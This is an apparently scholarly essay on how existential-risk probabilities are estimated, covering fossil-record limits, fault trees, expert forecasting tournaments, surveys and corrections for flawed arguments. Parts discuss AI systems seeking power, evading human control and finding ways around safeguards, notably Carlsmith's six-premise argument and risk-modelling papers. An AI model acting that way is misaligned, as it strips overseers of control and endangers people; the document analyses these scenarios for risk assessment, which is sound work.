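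A long survival would be very unlikely if m were large, so they find the value of m that would give it only a 10 per cent chance. Setting exp(−mT) to 0.1 gives m = 2.3/T. The genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old, which puts the upper limit on m at about 1 in 870,000 a year. Counting only the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* raises the limit to 1 in 87,000. Under a stricter test, in which surviving those 200,000 years has a likelihood of one in a million, the limit is about 1 in 14,000.

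These likelihoods are the probabilities of surviving this long if the risk had a certain value, not the probabilities that the risk has that value. To get from one to the other, a person needs a prior, which is her credences about the risk before she considered the record. Unless her prior strongly favoured high natural risks, the record should leave her confident that they are low.

This method has the great advantage of not requiring a list of hazards. The limit covers asteroids, eruptions, natural diseases and any natural cause nobody has thought of. It does require judgement, both in deciding when "our" record began and in assuming that the risk has stayed constant or fallen since then. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues check their limit against the typical lifespans of other species, which are roughly consistent with it. For mammals, the highest estimate they cite is 1.8 extinctions per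 million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for one species. That is well below the *Homo sapiens* limit, although slightly above the stricter limit for *Homo*.

This method works only for risks that our ancestors also faced. Nobody had nuclear weapons for almost all of those 200,000 years, so humanity's survival through them is no evidence about nuclear war. Applying the same formula to the 80 years from 1946 to 2025 gives a much weaker upper limit, about 1 in 35 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that man-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, and illustrate this with a calculation for 1962. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the lower odds would imply a risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times their most cautious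 limit for natural causes. However, that limit is based on fossils, while the 1 in 3,000 is based on Kennedy's opinion and an assumed chance of extinction. They acknowledge that estimates for man-made risks rely far more on speculation.

Even natural hazards may have become more dangerous. Baum has warned that a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate, and a disease that once would have wiped out the population of a single region could now spread further by air travel. The survival record can still be used to check how large an increase in danger such claims require. For example, a claim that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year implies that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous under the most cautious limit, and at least 870 times under the strictest. Modern medicine and a much larger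 population also reduce the risk of extinction, and the net effect of all these changes has to be estimated without help from the fossil record.

### Only survivors can look back

People can examine their own species' past only if the species has survived, so they will always find a record of survival, however dangerous that past was. Researchers call the resulting gap in the evidence an "anthropic shadow". The gap is largest for events that would certainly kill everyone, such as an experiment that destroys the planet, because no observer could find one in their own past.

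Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how much this bias matters. They suppose that after *Homo sapiens* appears, a further step, such as the invention of language or science, must happen before anyone can study the record. In their simplest model, this step has a constant chance of happening each year. Correcting for the bias then raises the limit by less than a factor of two, even if the step is extremely unlikely. This is because in a very dangerous world, the few species that produced observers would mostly have done so quickly, before something killed them, so their observers would look back on a short history. Our long history is therefore evidence that our world was not so dangerous.

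The argument fails if observers can't appear quickly. If the step always takes exactly 200,000 years, everyone who studies the record will find at least 200,000 years of survival, whatever the risk was, so that part of the record is no evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed delay implausible, since biological and cultural change usually involves some luck. They also point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but spread widely in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If some groups could be more than 100,000 years ahead of others, science might also have come much earlier than it did.

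This is a good answer for the 200,000-year record, the one they tested. It seems weaker for the 2 million years of *Homo*, because the earliest members of the genus had much smaller brains and were very unlikely to develop science within a few thousand years. The limit of 1 in 87,000 is therefore more reliable than the tighter limit of 1 in 870,000. Other species provide some support for both limits, because when a mammal or an extinct relative of ours died out had much less bearing on whether humans would exist to study it.

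### Multiplying the steps

Even when a catastrophe has no record, there may be records of the steps that would lead to it. Engineers have used this idea for decades. The *Reactor Safety Study*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, was the first large-scale attempt to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure in this way. It used event trees, which run forward from a first fault through the safety systems that could stop it, and fault trees, which start from the disaster and work back. If several things must all go wrong, one multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them would be enough and all are unlikely, one can add their probabilities to get an approximate total.

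Multiplying the unconditional probabilities of several failures gives the probability that all of them occur only if the failures are independent. Suppose a reactor loses its cooling when two pumps both fail, and each fails on 1 in 100 occasions. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing both pumps is 1 in 10,000. If both pumps also depend on a power supply that fails on 1 in 1,000 occasions, the probability rises to about 1 in 900. Bayesian networks account for this dependence by giving each event a table of its probabilities under every combination of its causes.

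Researchers can have data on the steps in a causal model and still disagree about the probability. For example, some scientists modify influenza viruses to study how they might spread. Others have estimated the probability that this work will start a pandemic by multiplying the chance that someone catches the virus in a laboratory by the chance that containment then fails. Beard and colleagues report that two published estimates used this same model and differed by a factor of more than ten million. Ron Fouchier, who made one of them, argued that the risk is now lower than past accidents suggest because safety standards have risen. Accident records are evidence, but using them requires judging which laboratories and years are relevant.

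### Carlsmith's six premises

Almost every step towards an AI catastrophe is without precedent. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, nevertheless breaks one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. Each probability below is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so the probabilities can be multiplied together.

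| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, that make plans, and that understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
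| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent.

All six figures are Carlsmith's judgements of the evidence, not measured frequencies. He bases the first on investigations at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion as well as his own, and writes that he hasn't thought much about the sixth. Dividing the estimate into premises is useful mainly because it shows where people disagree. A sceptic who accepts every other figure but gives the third premise 4 per cent instead of 40 gets a product of 0.5 per cent, and the whole difference comes from that premise. The division also shows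 which figure new evidence would change. If the systems in the first premise came to exist, its probability would rise from 65 to 100 per cent and the product would rise to about 8 per cent, provided that nothing else changed.

Small changes to the figures have a large effect on the product. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points makes it 12 per cent, and lowering them by ten points makes it 2 per cent. Few people could say with confidence that the third premise should be 40 per cent rather than 50. When Carlsmith put in his own low and high figures, the result ran from about 1 per cent to about 40. All six figures are unlikely to be too low at once, so combining the extremes generally gives too wide a range. Carlsmith found that sampling values at random narrowed the range a bit, but he adds that this misses some of the ways the premises may be wrong together. He also says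 that his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and the considerations on his mind.

Carlsmith worries that the number of premises affects the answer. People are reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, and if they never go above 90 per cent, ten premises will bring the product down to 35 per cent and twenty to 12 per cent, however strong the case. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He admits that this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his figures consistent. Using fewer premises is also risky, because a single vague premise can hide several things that all have to happen.

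A subtler problem is that the premises can depend on one another. Suppose that three things must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and that controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each failure has a probability of 80 per cent, and if it is easy, 20 per cent. Each failure therefore has an overall probability of 50 per cent, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 per cent. But the first failure is evidence that the problem is hard, which raises the probability of the second to 68 per cent, and a second failure raises that of the third to 76 per cent. The correct probability of all three is 26 per cent. Carlsmith's method allows for this, because each of his figures assumes that the earlier premises are true. However, he doubts that people can fully imagine having learned that they are true, and someone who can't will set the later probabilities too low.

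The argument also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Someone might build such systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or systems that fall short of the first premise might seek power anyway. Carlsmith says he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit his premises. He doesn't include other kinds of catastrophe, such as people using AI to seize power. In a fault tree, each of these routes would be a separate branch that adds to the total. If his six figures are right, their product is therefore a lower bound on the probability he should give to catastrophe from AI in general. The actual risk could still be lower than the product, because the six figures may be too high.

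Two of his doubts are about the exercise as a whole. The scenario strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that visions of the future of this type are generally wrong. And the people with whom he most often discusses the subject are friends and colleagues who became so partly because they share his concern. He tried to allow for both in his figures, but there is no formula for doing so. (An estimate can also go wrong because the argument behind it is mistaken, which is a separate problem.)

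### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI

More recently, researchers have tried to apply the engineers' methods, known as probabilistic risk assessment, to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why they don't transfer easily. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers, find out how often each of them fails, and combine the results, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Developers also keep changing their systems, and an AI system, unlike a transformer, may itself find ways to fail that nobody anticipated, including ways around its safeguards.

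Their solution is to use broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. Assessors systematically review an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They then assign each harm a band for likelihood and another for severity, and record the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. Test results can inform the bands, but for a harm that has never occurred, the assessor has to judge which band is right. Two assessors may still disagree by several bands, but a critic can see why. This would address much of Beard and colleagues' criticism of the older estimates.

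*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on the state of the art for modeling AI risk, even though the European Union's code of practice requires AI developers to use it. The paper compares two leading proposals, one that estimates risk scenario by scenario and one that uses Bayesian networks. Analysts can update a Bayesian network with new evidence from tests of a system's abilities, simulated attacks or real incidents, and can use it to represent an attack whose later stages depend on the earlier ones.

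The method's drawback is the number of probabilities it needs. An event with five possible causes, each present or absent, needs 32, one for each combination. For a valve in a reactor, engineers can get many of the figures from maintenance records. Experts would have to estimate most of the figures for an AI system trying to evade human control, and Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates among the method's main problems.

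## Probabilities from expert judgement

When records and causal models are not enough to estimate a probability, someone has to supply it from judgement, often without a procedure. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his work on neural networks, called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. Hinton's two remarks are consistent, because a person can have a credence without having a method that produced it.

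### From a question to a number

Researchers who elicit probabilities more formally begin by defining the outcome because, as Baum pointed out, the probability depends on how severe an event must be to count. The question also needs an end date. If the risk of extinction were 10 per cent in every decade, the risk over the 74 years to 2100 would be 1 − 0.9^7.4, or 54 per cent. Comparing Hubinger's figure with a forecast for 2100 requires assuming something about how the risk changes over time.

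A clear question can still fail to elicit the probability that researchers want. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked a panel of experts to predict what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030. The average answer for the fastest scenario was 23 per cent. The institute first reported this as the scenario's probability, but changed the wording after critics objected. The answers were not probabilities of the scenarios, because someone who is 51 per cent sure that 30 per cent of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 99 per cent sure.

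Even specialists on familiar subjects have trouble with the formats used to elicit probabilities. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project in which experts on cancer of the oesophagus marked their probabilities on a line from 0 to 1. They found that the line gave them little guidance, and they tended to space their marks in a visually pleasing way. When asked instead to picture a hundred patients with particular characteristics, they found it nearly impossible because the disease is rare. Comparing each event with a lottery was slow, and many of the lotteries were hard to imagine. Someone estimating the probability of human extinction has no comparable cases to picture.

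People may then exchange reasons and revise their answers, which can spread both evidence and mistakes. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal imagines a prominent thinker who suggests 5 per cent for a new hazard. Other people defer to the figure, and 5 per cent soon becomes the moderate position. Researchers can guard against this by collecting private answers before any discussion, but people may still be influenced by figures they have already read. Finally, researchers combine the answers, usually by taking the median.

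### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most ambitious attempt to do all this for existential risk was the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to a post that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute, the 169 participants included 80 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. They worked in teams and competed for money. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the designers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to agree.

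The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The institute summarised the results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median forecasts for 2100 were as follows.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
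| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups' medians differ by a factor of about two for catastrophe in general and about eight for extinction caused by AI. Most of the eightfold gap comes from the forecasts of an AI catastrophe, which differ by a factor of almost six. Dividing each group's figure for AI extinction by its figure for AI catastrophe gives 25 per cent for the experts and 18 per cent for the superforecasters. This calculation is rough, because the ratio of two medians need not match any forecaster's view, but it suggests that the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause mass death, and much less about how likely such a disaster would be to cause extinction.

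The experts may not have been typical of their fields. Few busy specialists will spend months debating catastrophic risks, and those who already take the subject seriously are probably more willing than most. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views through discussion, although participants had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments. Perhaps the arguments were weak, or participants mostly looked for support for what they already believed. Researchers examined the disagreement further in a smaller study.

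### Sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. All the concerned participants were experts in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Lohn appears to be citing this study when he reports a 250-fold difference, but he gives estimates of 25 per cent and 0.1 per cent, which are probably from before the participants' discussion. If so, weeks of organised argument reduced the ratio between the groups' estimates from 250 to about 170.

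Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) reports that people sceptical of AI risk and people worried about it disagreed mainly about the long-term future of AI and about who had the burden of proof. A sceptic can say that human extinction is an extraordinary prediction that needs extraordinary evidence. A worried person can reply that building something more capable than people is itself extraordinary, so whoever calls it safe should have to show that it is. Each can consider the other's arguments and still find them inadequate, because the two don't accept the same standard of proof.

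Dylan Matthews, who wrote the Vox article, argues that the disagreement can't come from a lack of information, because in that case so much exposure to new information would have changed people's minds more. That is probably right about these 22 people. But even a great deal of shared evidence can leave two reasonable people far apart, as Bayes' rule shows when we write it in terms of odds (the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen):

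new odds = old odds × P(evidence | catastrophe) ÷ P(evidence | no catastrophe).

Suppose both groups learn something that they agree is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The concerned group should go from 20 per cent to 71 per cent, and the sceptics from 0.12 per cent to 1.2 per cent. Both would have updated correctly, but their odds would still differ by a factor of about 208. To go from 0.12 per cent to 20 per cent, the sceptics would need evidence that is about 208 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Few experiments on today's AI systems could provide that. The groups could therefore fail to converge even if everyone reasoned well, but their failure to do so shows how much each group's answer depended on its starting estimate.

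### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach far more people but give them less time to think. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish on AI since 2016. It collected answers for its fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian news outlet Portfolio, gives the main results. The median respondent put the probability that future AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The mean was 18.3 per cent.

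The median doubled, which makes the change look larger than it was. Many people give round answers of exactly 5 or 10 per cent, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when the share answering at least 10 per cent reaches half. In the 2023 survey that share was between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording. In the new survey it was 51 per cent across the three wordings combined.

AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and analysed answers from 1,580 people. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal from which it drew its list. Nobody knows whether the people who did not respond were more or less worried than those who did. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, and AI had changed a good deal by then.

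AI Impacts checks for the effect of wording by randomly giving people one of three versions of the extinction question. One version adds a limit of a hundred years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that all three versions had medians of 5 or 10 per cent in 2023. The similar medians are fairly reassuring, though a hundred-year limit ought to lower the answer if people think some of the risk comes later.

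Wording made much more difference to another question in the new survey. AI Impacts asked when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer was 2042. When it asked the same about machines being able to automate every occupation, the combined answer was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, although differences in the definitions may account for some of it. If AI researchers can be this inconsistent about their own subject, their answers about human extinction deserve no more trust.

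### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute's own surveys provide the strongest evidence against taking such figures at face value. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability was 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, it first gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for AI-caused extinction.

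The first answer is 750,000 times its replacement, and the second 600,000 times. titotal attributes the change to anchoring, a bias in which people's estimates stay close to numbers they have just seen or have in mind. Odds with a large X bring lotteries to mind, and several of the examples were very rare events. Percentages bring higher probabilities to mind, since people mostly use them for things between 1 and 100 per cent. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

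Neither figure is easy to defend. A typical mammal species has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of dying out in 77 years, at the highest extinction rate cited by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. The graduates' second answer was about 2,000 times lower. Humans are much more numerous and widespread than a typical mammal species, which lowers their risk, but they also have nuclear weapons, which raise it. As for the first answer, a person who never gives a probability below 1 per cent will overestimate the chance of almost every rare disaster.

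Modesty can make this worse. titotal imagines Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and has to estimate the probability of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be overconfident to be 99 per cent sure that there won't be one, so he says 5 per cent. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. If Ed gave 5 per cent to each of twenty unfamiliar disasters, he would have to expect one of them to happen.

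Experts and superforecasters might be less affected than the public. Many had already thought about these risks, and superforecasters are used to working with small probabilities. But the effect on the public was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. If a different format lowered the experts' median for AI extinction by a factor of 100, it would fall from 3 per cent to 0.03 per cent. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning experts to answer in percentages or odds, with and without examples, and it would be cheap compared with the tournament.

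Odds can also be misread. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), some readers take 1 in 700 to be a greater risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. It advises people who report risks to give the same figure in more than one format. A survey could also show respondents their answers as both percentages and odds, and ask whether they stand by them. Someone who has written 5 per cent may hesitate on seeing "1 in 20" next to the odds of being killed by lightning.

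titotal concludes that estimates of existential risk are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. That seems right for the graduates' figures, which reveal almost nothing about how likely they think extinction is. It is too strong for forecasters who can explain their answers, because a reader can check the explanation even if she ignores the number. (Whether asking for a number already makes a scenario seem plausible is a separate question.)

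### Combining answers that disagree

A policymaker who wants one number has to combine people's answers somehow, and when they disagree widely the result depends heavily on the method. Take the sceptics' 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's 20 per cent, and give them equal weight. The ordinary average is 10 per cent. Another common method, logarithmic pooling, takes the geometric mean of the odds:

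√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7 per cent.

Logarithmic pooling gives the same result whether the groups update on new evidence before the policymaker combines their answers or she combines them first and then updates. If the evidence is ten times as likely given a coming catastrophe, she gets 15 per cent either way. With ordinary averaging, she gets 36 per cent if the groups update first and 53 per cent if she combines first. But if the groups divide the total risk among several causes, ordinary averaging ensures that their average answers for the causes add up to their average answer for the total. Logarithmic pooling doesn't guarantee this, and it makes the combined answer zero if even one person answers zero.

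A few wild answers hardly affect the median, but a table of medians for separate risks and their total can violate the rules of probability even when each person's answers satisfy them. Suppose that three people give probabilities of 1, 5 and 1 per cent to extinction by pandemic, and 5, 1 and 1 per cent to extinction by AI, and treat the two as exclusive. The median for each cause is 1 per cent, so the medians add up to 2 per cent. But the three people's totals are 6, 6 and 2 per cent, which gives a median total of 6 per cent.

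Combining answers does generally improve accuracy. On the tournament questions whose answers are now known, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters were, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Individual errors partly cancel out, but errors that people share do not. If each of n forecasters has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

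σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n.

If the errors of 100 forecasters are uncorrelated, the typical error of their average is a tenth of one person's. With a correlation of 0.3, the typical error is still more than half of one person's, and recruiting thousands more people would barely reduce it. People who work on AI risk read many of the same arguments, so their errors are probably correlated. The same may be true of superforecasters who have learned to expect things to stay mostly as they are.

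### What a track record can show

The institute has scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects such as AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. This is partly because many of the questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that did not occur, and these rules do well on such questions. Always predicting no change would also be correct about human extinction until it happened, so a good record for that rule is little evidence that it can be used to estimate extinction risk.

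The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the scored questions and their forecasts of long-term risks, so the results do not show who is right about existential risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned of this difficulty in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* before the tournament began. Forecasters improve when they get quick feedback, but feedback about existential risk is very slow, and it is hard to find short-term events that can serve as proxies for long-term ones.

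Even waiting until 2100 would not do much to show which group's estimate is better. If the experts' 3 per cent for AI extinction is right, the chance of avoiding it is 97 per cent, and if the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is right, it is 99.62 per cent. Avoiding extinction would therefore favour the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only 1.03. If there were 100 independent risks of this kind and none led to disaster, the factor would be about 14, which is fairly strong evidence, but there are not 100 independent ways for AI to cause human extinction by 2100.

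Forecasters have also consistently underestimated AI progress. The figures below are the average probabilities each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
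| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert still substantially underestimates progress.

These results are only limited evidence that the superforecasters also underestimated the risk of extinction. The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, the combined factor would be about 65 in the experts' favour. However, all four measure the same general improvement in AI, so the first surprise provides most of the evidence, and the true factor is probably much closer to that of a single question. The results also show who better understood the speed of AI progress, which is only part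 of what an extinction forecast requires.

Such a forecast is the product of the probability of very capable AI by 2100 and the probability of extinction if it arrives. If forecasters have underestimated progress, the first probability should go up, but it can't exceed 1. Suppose that a superforecaster reached 0.38 per cent by giving 30 per cent to very capable AI and 1.3 per cent to extinction if it arrives. Becoming certain that it will arrive would raise her answer only to 1.3 per cent. She could reach the experts' 3 per cent this way only if she had started with a probability below 13 per cent for very capable AI this century. Many forecasters are now well above that. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute's median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists.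 A person with that view can raise her extinction estimate by at most a quarter by becoming more confident that very capable AI will arrive.

Faster progress could also affect the second factor, because it leaves developers and governments less time to make AI safe. It might also reveal a general habit of expecting too little change, in which case superforecasters should trust their low figures less. But the same participants expected too much change in green technology. Superforecasters predicted that by 2024 capture plants would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The record therefore supports correcting forecasts about AI much better than it supports correcting low probabilities in general. Given the arithmetic, I think superforecasters should probably have raised their estimates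 somewhat, but the evidence falls well short of requiring the experts' number.

 

This would be easier to judge if questions specified how fast AI progresses, and the institute has begun to ask such questions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round in which the institute asked its panel for the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity, both from any source and directly from AI. For many of the questions in that round, it asked forecasters to consider particular scenarios of AI progress. If two people give the same answer for a fast scenario, they disagree only about how likely that scenario is, and events in the next few years can help to settle that. If their answers for the same scenario still differ by a factor of a hundred, better forecasts of AI progress will not resolve the disagreement.

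## When the argument behind an estimate may be wrong

Someone who calculates a tiny probability of catastrophe may have made a mistake, and the mistake may be far more likely than the catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this thought into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so by the rules of probability

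P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose that a safety report gives a risk of one in a billion. That figure is only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. A reader who finds the argument convincing might still allow a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. For her,

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

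Her credence should be about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the report instead claims to prove that the catastrophe is impossible, her credence should still be about one in a million, because the first term is then zero but the second doesn't change.

A flawed argument can make a risk look too high or too low. Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated figure is one in a billion, the true probability can be only slightly lower but could be much higher, so allowing for error tends to raise the estimate. With larger figures, the correction can go either way. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's 5 per cent for an AI catastrophe, but thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that his argument is unsound and would give only 1 per cent in that case, should lower her estimate to 4.2 per cent.

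The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* uses an election forecast to show which way doubt about a model should move an estimate. If a statistical model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, any doubt about the model should move a reader back towards what she would have believed without it, perhaps 50 per cent. In a lottery with a billion tickets, she would start by giving each ticket a one in a billion chance, and doubt about how the lottery works would not change that estimate, because a mistake is no more likely to favour one ticket than another.

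This also limits how reassuring one argument can be. If a reader is 99 per cent sure that an argument is sound, P(X) can't be less than a hundredth of P(X | not A). If P(X | not A) equals her credence in X before she heard the argument, the argument can reduce that credence by a factor of a hundred at most, however small the probability in its conclusion.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues used journal retraction rates as evidence about P(not A). Cokol and colleagues found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the papers in a large biomedical database. They estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions were for honest errors. Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted.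 They add that the hard sciences may be less prone to error.

They divide the ways an argument can fail into three: the background theory may be inadequate, the model may leave out something important, or somebody may have miscalculated. The probability that all is well is then

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct).

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, 20 to 40 million years, was wrong because his theory left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 because its designers' model neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. As evidence of how often calculations go wrong, Ord and colleagues cite hospital drug charts, where about 1 to 2 per cent of entries contain a dosing error even though lives depend on them. They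 think 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable guess for the chance of error in a simple calculation in a risk assessment.

The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. In 1999 Dar and colleagues estimated the risk that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator, would produce "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into strange matter. Using an argument of about 30 steps, they put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3 per cent chance of containing at least one.

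The argument by Dar and colleagues did contain a flaw. They had relied on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars and planets we see. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this ignored the anthropic shadow, the gap in the evidence that arises because only survivors can look back. They corrected for it and arrived at a limit of one in a trillion a year. The case is good evidence that experts overlook flaws, but because the corrected limit was lower than the original, it gives no reason to think that those flaws conceal disasters.

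### The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider

Critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), built by the physics laboratory CERN, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces how the reassurances changed. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC could, on certain assumptions. In 2003, a CERN group answered that any such black hole would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, which theorists predict but nobody has observed. In 2004, a pioneer of the theory of black hole evaporation questioned it, and CERN commissioned another study.

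Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published that study in 2008. Ord and colleagues admire its structure of three lines of defence, each of which matters only if those before it fail. First, several different theories predict that small black holes decay. Second, cosmic rays should have been making the same kind of black hole for billions of years. The Earth's survival is therefore reassuring unless such holes quickly lose their electric charge and fly through the planet, and current physics suggests that a hole that couldn't evaporate couldn't lose its charge either. Third, even a stable, neutral black hole would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet or grow so quickly that those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

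Two physicists wrote all three of these arguments for one paper, so a single mistake could undermine them all. If each argument has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and they are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared mistake raises that to about 1 in 1,000, which makes the three arguments together much less reassuring.

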